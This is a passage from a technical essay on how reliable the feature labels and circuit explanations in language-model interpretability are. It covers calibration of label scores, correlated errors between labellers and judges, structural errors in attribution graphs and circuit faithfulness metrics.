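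To calibrate a score, a researcher needs a sample of labels she has checked by other means. She decides what counts as true, then draws labels at random from the kind of graph she wants to explain. Reviewers judge each label without seeing its score. They need texts that activate the feature, texts that fit the label, and near misses, such as texts about Georgia for the label "Texas". The researcher then groups the labels by score and counts how many in each group are true.

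Suppose 60% of the labels with scores near 0.45 turn out to be true, and 90% of those with scores near 0.8. A new label with a score of 0.45 then has about a 60% chance of being true, and the researcher can use that figure to calculate story accuracy. If the score carries no information, as the correlation of −0.1 suggests for the top GPT-4 labels, labels with high and low scores will be true about equally often. The researcher then learns the average error rate but can't tell which labels are more likely to be true.

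*Sparse Readout Prism* includes a small audit of its feature labels. One author checked whether each label described the tokens that the feature promotes most. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the features three times from those tokens alone, without seeing the author's labels. An audit for calibration would also need reviewers with no stake in the result and evidence about what activates each feature.

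Reviewers make mistakes too. Let a be the share of true labels that they reject and b the share of false labels that they accept. If e is the real label error rate, the share they reject is r = e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a, which rearranges to

e = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose reviewers reject 15% of labels. If they reject 5% of the correct labels (a) and accept 20% of the wrong ones (b), the real error rate is about 13%. The researcher can estimate a and b by including some features whose function she already knows.

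The sample has to be fairly large because small differences in the error rate matter a lot in a long story. If perfect reviewers found ten wrong labels in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If errors are independent, the chance that all the labels in a ten-label story are right would then be between 15% and 57%. Even if the reviewers found no wrong labels, the real error rate could still be about 3%, which would make that chance 74%.

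Yan and colleagues offer an alternative for vision models that could also suit language models. They resample the test data many times, choose the best label each time, and collect the results into a set that contains the right label with a guaranteed probability. A set containing "Texas" and "American South" would show a reader what remains uncertain. But the method chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so it can't help if the right description isn't on it.

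A calibration applies only to labels like those in the sample. If the researcher changes the labelling model, the test texts or the dictionary, the same score may correspond to a different probability that the label is wrong. A random sample of features will include many simple word detectors, so its error rate would probably be too low for the middle-layer features that an explanation's conclusion often depends on.

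## Are label errors independent?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that label errors are independent. But the labels in a story usually come from the same language model, the same texts and the same transcoder, so the same problem may cause several errors. *Correlated errors* are errors that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. For a given label error rate, positive correlation makes it more likely that every label in a story is right, because the errors are concentrated in fewer stories. It also makes redundancy less useful, because when one label is wrong, the labels that could have revealed the mistake are more likely to be wrong too.

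### Limits under any dependence

Suppose a researcher writes 100 stories with ten labels each, and 5% of the labels are wrong. That makes 50 wrong labels. If no story contains more than one, they spoil 50 stories, and story accuracy under the strict standard is 50%. If they fill five stories completely, the other 95 are entirely right. No other arrangement gives a result outside this range. In general, if label i is wrong with probability eᵢ,

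max(0, 1 − Σeᵢ) ≤ P(all labels right) ≤ 1 − max eᵢ

The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the labels' individual chances of error. The upper limit holds because an explanation can't be right more often than its least reliable label.

| Story | Lower limit | If independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels, 1% error rate | 90% | 90% | 99% |
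| 5 labels, 5% error rate | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 labels, 5% error rate | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 labels, 10% error rate | 0% | 35% | 90% |

When errors are rare and the explanation is short, independent errors make its accuracy nearly as low as it can be, so the serial formula can't overstate that accuracy by much. For ten labels with a 10% error rate, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. That range is too wide to be useful, so the researcher needs a model of how the errors depend on one another.

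### A shared-cause model

Some stories are harder to label than others, perhaps because the prompt contains an ambiguous word or the transcoder handles its subject badly. A simple model gives each story its own error rate, which applies independently to every label in it. The rates vary between stories according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of wrong labels in a story then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with

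e = α / (α + β) and ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

where e is the average error rate and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two labels of the same story. If ρ is 0, every story has the same error rate. If ρ is 1, every story is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance that all m labels are right is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

The chance that all the labels in an explanation are right is the product of each label's chance of being right given that the earlier ones were. At an error rate of 10%, each of these factors would be 0.90 if errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, the factors rise from 0.90 for the first label to 0.93 for the second and 0.98 for the tenth, because a run of correct labels suggests that the explanation is easy to label.

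| Correlation, at a 10% error rate | 5 labels all right | 10 labels all right | 20 labels all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 48% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 64% | 55% |

The labels in the bottom row are no more accurate than those in the top row, and a ten-label story still contains one error on average. With independent errors, 65% of stories contain an error, and those average about 1.5 errors each. At a correlation of 0.3, only 36% contain an error, but those average 2.8. Because correlation concentrates errors in fewer stories, it can reduce the share of stories that meet a standard allowing some errors. For example, the chance that at least 80% of the labels in a twenty-label story are true falls from 96% to 84%.

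Correlation also makes spot checks more informative. If a researcher finds one wrong label, the chance that each other label in the story is wrong rises from 10% to 37%. If she checks three labels and all are correct, the other seven are all correct 81% of the time, compared with 48% if errors were independent.

To estimate the correlation, she can audit several labels from each of many graphs and count how often two labels from the same graph are both wrong:

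ρ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

With a 10% error rate, two labels would both be wrong 1% of the time if their errors were independent. If both were wrong 3.7% of the time, the correlation between their errors would be 0.3. At that correlation, checking 100 labels from ten graphs estimates the error rate about as precisely as checking 27 independent labels, so an audit should cover many graphs.

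### What correlation does to a vote

How much a majority vote reduces errors depends on how correlated the label errors are within a supernode. If each of five labels is wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 5.8% of the time when the errors are independent and 15% of the time when their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, adding more labels barely helps, since the majority is still wrong 14% of the time with nine labels and about 12% of the time with an unlimited number.

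A five-step explanation with five labels per step would then be right about 44% of the time, assuming that errors in different steps are independent. That is better than the 33% for one label per step, but much worse than the 74% for five independent labels. With the worst possible dependence, voting is less accurate than using a single label. If exactly three of the five labels were wrong whenever any were, the majority would be wrong a third of the time, compared with a fifth for a single label.

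Under the strict standard, a researcher would therefore prefer errors that are correlated between steps but not within them. The reverse may well happen, because features in one supernode have similar snippets and meanings, and a labeller that misreads one will presumably misread the others.

### Where shared errors come from

Using one language model for several jobs is a source of shared error. Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini for both labelling and grouping, so one mistake can affect both. They acknowledge that they tested only one labelling model. Arora and colleagues divide the work further, using Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise the best descriptions of each supernode. Claude usually also receives top snippets, so it could in principle detect a description that doesn't fit.

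Judges can share the labeller's mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models. A judge grading feature labels from a related model may likewise accept wrong labels.

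*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses two judges and keeps the lower score. The judges agreed well with human annotators on descriptions (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but less well on validation plans (0.48). If each judge accepted 20% of false labels, both would accept 4% of them with independent errors, and 8.8% with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors.

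The prompt is another source of correlated errors. When GPT-5 mini groups features, its input includes the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. If these include "Dallas" and "Austin", "Texas" is the obvious name for any group of features related to the South, and "say a capital" is the obvious name for any group that promotes place names. Errors in these names are hard to notice because the names form a consistent explanation that the labeller could have written without a graph.

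Published explanations have a similar effect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that seemed competitive with human experts on six circuit-analysis tasks, but warns that such systems may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. The experts' explanations can also be subjective or incomplete. The Dallas story is widely known, so a labeller that reproduces it hasn't necessarily read the features correctly. A researcher could test this by showing the labeller the same features with a decoy prompt about Atlanta. If the labels change from "Texas" to "Georgia", they came from the prompt.

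Labellers who read the same texts can make the same error even when the labellers are unrelated. Suppose 80% of the texts that activate a feature are about Texas and the rest are about other Southern states. Five random texts would all be about Texas 33% of the time, and everyone who read those five would probably write "Texas". Three labellers with separate random samples would all be misled only about 3.5% of the time. But pipelines usually show the texts with the strongest activations. If those are all about Texas, drawing a separate sample of them for each labeller won't prevent the error, and the researcher also needs texts that activate the feature more weakly.

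Birardi and Paulo avoid this problem by testing features on newly written sentences. But those sentences are about the concepts in the prompt, so the expected explanation can still influence the labels.

All these labellers also depend on the feature dictionary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists absorption as a common pitfall. In absorption, a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to activate on some examples of it. For instance, a "Texas" feature might stay inactive on "Dallas" because a more specific feature activates instead. Adding labellers can't correct this gap, but a second dictionary might reveal it.

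### Agents that build on their own readings

An agent that explores a graph step by step can turn one mistake into several. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, presents a multi-agent system that answers questions such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The system moves through an attribution graph over several hops and can use tools to steer features. On three tasks, including drawing out hidden knowledge and finding jailbreaks, it matched or exceeded baselines that didn't use the graph. These results measure the system's usefulness, not whether it interpreted each node correctly. If its interpretation of one node determines which node it opens next, or how it interprets the next one, its errors will be correlated.

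Suppose an agent misreads 5% of nodes after a correct reading and 50% after a wrong one. Over ten steps, its average error rate is about 8.3%. If errors were independent at that rate, 42% of stories would be entirely right, but the real share is 60%. A story fails the strict standard at its first mistake, so later mistakes don't change that share. They do raise the average number of errors in a failed story to 2.1, compared with 1.25 if the error rate stayed at 5% after a mistake.

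Agents in other settings do seem to keep their early interpretations. In a simulated medical case in *Ask WhAI* (2025), early notes in a patient's record strongly influenced later reasoning, even when new evidence contradicted them. Hiding the notes reduced the effect. Beliefs changed most reliably when a moderator or a prompt pointed out the contradiction. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a research agent never overturned a hypothesis it had initially given a probability above 0.7. Its first guesses may have been good, or it may have interpreted the evidence to fit them.

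*Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies an earlier point at which bias can enter, when a model chooses what evidence to collect. People show this bias in the psychologist Peter Wason's classic task, where they have to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many test only sequences that they expect to fit their first guess, so they never discover that the real rule is broader. Similarly, an agent that has labelled one node "Texas" could open only the nodes it expects to support an explanation involving Texas.

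*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the question and the documents the same and changes only the starting conditions, for example by putting a different document first or suggesting a wrong hypothesis. A researcher could adapt this design to test whether a wrong label in an attribution graph affects the labels an agent gives later. The agent would get a wrong label for the first node in half of the runs, and the researcher would compare the later labels between the two halves.

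Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, measured what happens when models build on their own answers, though not in interpretability. They trained small models to find routes through one-room grids, then joined the predicted routes to make training labels for larger grids. The models trained on these labels and repeated the process for 12 rounds. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms finished with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% finished at 19.4%.

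If errors in each room were independent and training had no effect, joined routes of these lengths would be correct about 96% and 25% of the time on average. Both models did worse, which would make sense if mistakes from one round affected the next. The comparison is only rough because the trained models solve each large grid directly.

Shin and colleagues show that labels made by joining smaller answers are still more accurate than direct labels whenever the errors in those answers and the errors from joining them add up to less than the direct error rate. The joined labels were more accurate in program generation and multi-hop question answering.

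Mistakes in their other tasks clustered. To add long numbers, the method splits them into blocks, adds each pair of blocks, and joins the sums. For 1160 + 2245, it correctly gets 33 and 105 for the two pairs, but joins them into 33105 instead of 3405. The same error occurs whenever a carry crosses the boundary between blocks, and improvement stopped until the researchers filtered out those cases.

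In a third task, the models had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. Accuracy was high overall but near zero when a run crossed the join between two strings and was three symbols longer than any run within either string. Almost every answer can therefore be wrong for one type of case even when the average error rate is low.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them avoids fewer errors than it would if they failed independently. Multiple-choice tests make this easy to check, because two models either choose the same wrong option or they don't. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard. If they had chosen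 at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Switching to a more accurate labeller could therefore reduce the error rate but make the remaining errors more correlated.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, then scored the pair's extra agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum).

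Tieman and Markou also measured how differently two models write by compressing their responses to open-ended prompts together, since responses with shared patterns compress into less space. After correcting for byte frequency, they found an average error-agreement score of 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. The score was almost the same across pairs grouped by differences in meaning. A researcher might therefore choose a second labeller by this measure rather than by who made it. However, the association is weak, with a partial rank correlation of −0.216, and even the least similar pairs shared mistakes more often than expected by chance.

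*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered legal questions incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

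*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is approximate. A surprising event can also make all good forecasters wrong at the same time.

None of these studies measured errors in feature labels. A label can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, which should make identical mistakes rarer, but labellers often see the same misleading snippets, which should make them more common. Suppose two labellers are each wrong 20% of the time and, when both are wrong, give matching labels 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, 3.6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 7.1% are wrong. Agreement would still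 be useful evidence that a label is right, but the agreed labels would be wrong about twice as often as they would be if errors were independent.

### Illusory robustness

Wimsatt's case for redundancy depends on independent routes. He used the term "illusory robustness" for a result that seems to have independent support but doesn't. He warned that good researchers can miss the problem for a long time, and that several methods can help hide one another's biases.

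His main example was group selection, in which evolution favours traits because they help whole groups survive and reproduce. By 1978, twelve mathematical models seemed to show that it rarely mattered in nature. The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overpower selection on individuals acting in the opposite direction. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One of the assumptions was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce.

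The models came from biologists on both sides of the argument, but they still weren't independent. Wimsatt blamed a shared habit of treating groups as collections of individuals. Twelve labels written by different companies' models could likewise agree because the models all started from the same top snippets.

Philosophers disagree about what independence should mean here. In the simplest sense, two methods are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. Good methods can't meet this standard, because they tend to agree on the truth. Wimsatt's later requirement was that their failures be independent, so that learning one method gave a wrong result doesn't make it more likely that the other did too.

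Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, objects that this excludes some of the best examples in science. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water and wondered whether something alive in the pollen was causing the motion. He repeated the experiment with powdered minerals and saw the same motion. The two experiments could have failed for many of the same reasons, such as a fault in how he suspended the particles, but the second was still valuable because it ruled out living matter as the cause. For Schupbach, a new method adds support when the favoured explanation predicts the same result as before and a remaining rival predicts a different one.

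A check on a label is more useful when a rival explanation predicts a different result. Suppose the labeller may have guessed the label "Texas" from the prompt. A second labeller that sees the same prompt would probably make the same guess, so its agreement adds little evidence that the label is correct. Hiding the prompt is a better check, because the label should change if it was guessed from the prompt.

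Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits cases like Brown's but argues that it fails for many cases of agreement between scientific models. A claim about the world can explain why several models imply it only when combined with the claim that the models are adequate for the question, just as a person's weight explains the reading on a bathroom scale only if the scale works. Harris argues that the account doesn't apply when models make incompatible assumptions about a system and researchers want to confirm that the models' shared result is true of that system.

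Agreement between labellers has a similar limitation. It supports "this feature represents Texas" only if we also assume that the labellers can recognise such a feature. Interventions on the language model are closer to Brown's experiments. But to estimate how accurate a multi-step explanation is, the researcher still needs to know how often its labels are wrong together, as Wimsatt's requirement implies. Schupbach's rule helps her choose the next check but doesn't provide that frequency.

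### Recording what each claim rests on

Shared causes are easier to find if researchers record the evidence behind each claim. Lan and colleagues propose source-based auditing, which traces every claim to the assumptions, evidence, experiments and other claims it depends on. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

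A record for part of a Dallas story might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Labeller saw the prompt | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| These features represent Dallas | Top snippets | Yes | None |
| These features represent Texas | Top snippets and promoted tokens | Yes | Swap with California |
| These features favour capitals | Promoted tokens | Yes | None |

All three labels depend on a labeller that saw the prompt, so a researcher who discovers that the prompt influenced one of them has reason to recheck the others. An experiment also supports the Texas label, so it depends less on the labeller. The record would also need to name the labelling model, the transcoder and the source of the snippets.

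For agents, the record also has to include the order of events. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduces a protocol that makes a research agent log each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief. An agent that followed an ordinary plan spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs, so it was hard to trace which evidence had led to its conclusions. With the full log, a reviewer who finds a mistaken reading can find every later reading that relied on it.

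Lan and colleagues propose auditing but do not test whether it improves accuracy, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Someone also has to look for the shared entries. Wade could find the assumptions behind the twelve group-selection models by reading them, but he compared the models closely only after beetle experiments had contradicted their predictions.

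## Do correct labels add up to a correct story?

A story can be false even if all its labels are true. Any mistake that causes this is a *structural error*. Suppose all five labels in the Dallas story are true, and a researcher concludes that Haiku reached "Austin" only by way of Texas. Her conclusion is false, because the graph also contains shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin". In general, a story may leave out a step or a connection, or a parallel route may produce the answer. The graph may describe the replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the MLP layers, better than it describes the real one. The text may also make claims that the graph doesn't support.

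### A ceiling on story accuracy

Let s be the probability that a story contains a structural error. If structural errors and label errors are independent, then

P(story right) = (1 − s)(1 − e)^m

For a story with ten labels, this gives:

| Label error rate | s = 0% | s = 10% | s = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% | 24% |
| 5% | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| 1% | 90% | 81% | 63% |
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 70% |

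The bottom row gives the maximum story accuracy, 1 − s, however good the labels are. This limit holds even if the two kinds of error are correlated, because a story with a structural error is wrong whatever its labels. If 30% of stories contain a structural error, a researcher can't reach 80% accuracy at any story length. If she would settle for 50% and the label error rate is 5%, her stories can have at most six labels, compared with 13 if there were no structural errors.

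Even when every label is correct, a story may be less likely to be correct the longer it is. If each link has a 3% chance of leaving out a step, independently of the others, a ten-link story has a 26% chance of missing at least one step, and a twenty-link story has a 46% chance.

### What the graph leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues describe several prompts where their graphs miss the main part of the computation. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for "Sally" lead straight to features for saying "Sally". Those labels may well be correct, but they don't explain how the model found the name. In much simpler models, attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) pick out "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt". The method freezes attention, so a step like this can't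 appear in the graph.

The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active just after "(b)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Investigation by hand found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they have a large effect.

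In other cases, researchers can't trace the explanation past the transcoder's error nodes. When someone asked for a password-stealing macro in scrambled capitals, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. Even in one example graph for an ordinary prompt, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began in error nodes.

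A graph also shows only active features, but the explanation may depend on an inactive one. Haiku has features for "can't answer", which other features suppress when the question is about a familiar person. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin to find these features.

In their simplified diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues often deliberately leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. For that reason, they chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams alone could explain. Leaving these parts out is a sensible way to present a graph, but a reader who takes the diagram to be complete will have a false account of the model's behaviour, even if every label is correct.

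### When the graph describes a different model

When transcoder features replace all the MLP layers of the 18-layer research model, the resulting model predicts the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test is demanding because it excludes tokens that the original predicts with high confidence, and because one error anywhere in the computation can make the output wrong.

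The graph for a single prompt includes corrections that make the replacement model's activations and output match the original's exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared the effects. The effects diverged gradually in direction but much faster in size, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this is partly because the replacement model holds fixed a step that normally rescales the activations.

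The choice of transcoder also involves a trade-off, because a cross-layer transcoder gives a shorter explanation but can hide structure. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph merges the repeated features and hides this reinforcement. If the real model works as the per-layer graph shows, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism even though "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" are correct labels.

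In the researchers' capital-city example, merging shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. With a 5% label error rate, that would raise the chance that every label on a path is correct from about 83% to 89%. If merging also introduced structural errors in 7% of paths, it would cancel the gain.

### Parallel routes and missing connections

A researcher who tests a story by intervening on the model can be misled if the model has another route to the same answer. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads copy a name into the output, and backup heads do a similar job when she switches the main ones off. If the answer barely changes, she may conclude that the main heads don't matter, although they normally do the copying.

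The opposite mistake is also possible. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Makelov and colleagues replaced part of a model's activations with values from another prompt. Some apparent causal effects came from pathways that are normally dormant. Swapping Texas features for California features could conceivably mislead in the same way, if the strongly amplified California features reached "Sacramento" by a route that the Texas features never use.

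Correct accounts of two skills may also fail to explain how a model combines them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs need one rule, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of each. Others combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r". For each kind of proof, they looked for a small set of components that was enough to preserve the model's answers.

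The sets for combined proofs included components that were in none of the corresponding single-rule sets. In a model with many weights fixed at zero, switching these components off made the model worse at combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs. A researcher who had correctly labelled every component for "and" and for "or" would still be missing part of "and-or". The study doesn't use labels. It also found that the overlap between extracted circuits depends on how researchers compare them, so the exact list of extra components may depend on the method.

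### What a whole-circuit test can show

To check for missing parts, researchers can test a whole circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. They keep the circuit, disable the rest of the model, and see whether the behaviour survives. The result is a faithfulness score. One version is

F = (L_circuit − L_empty) / (L_model − L_empty)

where L is the average lead of the right answer over its strongest rival in the model's raw scores. A circuit that preserves the model's full lead scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0.

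Such scores depend on the researcher's method as well as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define how to disable the rest of a model. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. One option is to replace activations with their average over many prompts, which removes whatever varies between the prompts but keeps whatever they share, such as general grammar. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes in these choices could alter a score greatly.

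Their main example was the most studied circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later scored a hand-made circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. The circuit scored 0.956 when average activations replaced the other heads, but only 0.644 when the replacements came from similar prompts with different names.

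Zhang and colleagues also tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. With average activations as replacements, the hand-made circuit and three automatically found ones gave the same answer as GPT-2 Small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. On the prompts it got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time. Overall agreement was still high because GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. The hand-made circuit reproduced 15.2% of these errors but matched the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

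The explanation failed to reproduce many of the model's errors largely because it left out parts of the model. The researchers searched for heads to restore at particular positions in the sentence, and the 63 additions they chose raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

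They then traced how the restored heads changed the answer on the 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced and the original did not. The original circuit has heads that stop the model from copying the repeated name, and others that copy the remaining one. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which alters the signal between these two groups. Feeding the altered signal into the original circuit made it choose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers replaced the object information, for example by substituting "snack" for "bone", the larger circuit gave the right name on 107. So the labels for the original heads can be reasonable even though the story doesn't explain why the model chose the wrong name.

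The difference doesn't appear on every task. On a task about Python documentation, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Errors also tend to be close calls, which small changes can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the difference shrank on several tasks, though it remained in every test of the name task. They regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

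The circuit with the higher faithfulness score can be the wrong one to choose. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same automatic method had found for the same task. In some cases, the circuit with the higher score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts than another circuit the method had already found.

The usual whole-circuit test provides almost no evidence about individual labels, because it doesn't use them. If a researcher swapped the names "Texas" and "capital" in the Dallas story, the circuit would get the same score. Circuits therefore pass equally often whether their labels are true or false, and a pass doesn't change the odds that a label is true. This means the test can't lower e, though it may lower s.

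A test that replaces each feature's activations with predictions from its label does depend on the labels. Suppose a story has ten labels, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the story passes the test 90% of the time if all the labels are true and 30% of the time if any are false. A pass raises the chance that all ten are true from 60% to 82%. A failure lowers that chance to 18%, but it raises each label's chance of being wrong only from 5% to about 10%, so the researcher still has to test the labels one by one to find any mistakes.

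### When analyses of the same model disagree

Structural error is hard to measure in a real model because nobody knows the true structure. But disagreement between analyses gives a lower limit on the error. If two analyses contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so when a share D of all pairs disagree, the average error rate is at least D/2.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured disagreement on the name task in GPT-2 Small. The study combined seven kinds of analyst's choices, such as how to search for a circuit, how to disable the rest of the model and how to score the result. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and the rest failed a rule for choosing the circuit's size.

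The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour in a large number of components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, placed it in a few components, mostly in late layers. These two statements partly describe circuits of different sizes, so both could be true of the same model, although Mahale calls them contradictory. A model's few strongest connections could be in late layers while most of its weaker ones are in early layers.

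A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and considers only whether they lie mainly in early, middle or late layers. The analyses then disagreed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. This means the methods find something real, but if there is one right answer for each size, at least about 14% of the analyses are wrong. The figure could be much higher, because analyses can also agree on a wrong answer.

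Mahale found that the circuits' agreement on which prompts they succeeded on was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015). This is evidence against the objection that the circuits carry out the same computation and analysts are describing one mechanism in different ways. But the study covers one task in one small, old model, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. Its circuits also consist of unlabeled attention heads and MLP layers, so the 14% is not an estimate of s for attribution graphs.

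A similar dispute arose over much smaller networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining two elements of a set into a third, such as following one shuffle of a deck with another. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the computation using representation theory, which treats the elements as matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues explained it using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the larger one. Lan and colleagues cite these two contradictory studies in their case for auditing. The third study, by Wu and colleagues, reconciled them in one framework.

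A reviewer who checked either paper alone would have had no obvious reason to reject it. If each paper described some parts of the networks correctly, more checks on those parts wouldn't have shown which overall account was right, and it took a third analysis covering both papers to settle that.

### From the graph to the text

The last step where a structural error can enter is writing the explanation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains graphs to non-specialists. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which reads both text and images, to label the features of a smaller language model, OLMo-2, and write an explanation of the graph. Qwen then splits this explanation into separate claims. A program checks numbers and connections against the stored data, and Qwen uses fixed rules to judge claims about meaning.

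For circuits, the checks confirmed 45 of 46 claims in the overviews, 132 of 137 in accounts of smaller parts of the graph, and 120 of 125 in accounts of single features. The paper's table therefore shows 11 failures, about 3.6% of the claims, although the results are "uniformly perfect" according to its text. If failures were independent, a text with ten claims would pass completely about 70% of the time. If the story also relied on ten labels that each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that it was entirely correct would fall from 60% to about 42%.

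The checks also accept some claims too easily. For a prompt about the capital of France, one claim mentions a layer-10 feature for "country-related terms". It passed because its wording matched the stored label, which Qwen had written itself, so a claim repeating a false label would have passed too. Another claim describes features in layers 19 and 20 as "building upon the earlier activations". This is a causal claim, but the published evidence for it is matching feature names and a judgement that middle layers generally work this way. A claim that early layers encode the basic elements of the text passed because it fits a "well-established general principle", and would presumably have passed for any prompt.

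A stricter check would require an edge in the graph for every causal verb in the text, and a search for other paths whenever the text implies that a route is the only one. Passing this check would show only that the text matches the graph.

### Measuring the effect of length directly

It is still an open question whether a story's accuracy falls with length as the formula predicts. The closest evidence is the comparison between the replacement model and the real one, where discrepancies grow from layer to layer. But that comparison is of activations, not labelled stories, and there may be no published experiment that scores stories of different lengths against a known computation.

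Networks for such an experiment already exist. InterpBench is a collection of 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to test a faster way of finding circuits, and scores each result by how far its structure differs from the known one. Researchers could instead plant chains of different lengths, ask labellers who don't know the answer to write stories about them, and record how many stories are entirely right. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

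ln P(story right) = ln(1 − s) + m ln(1 − e)

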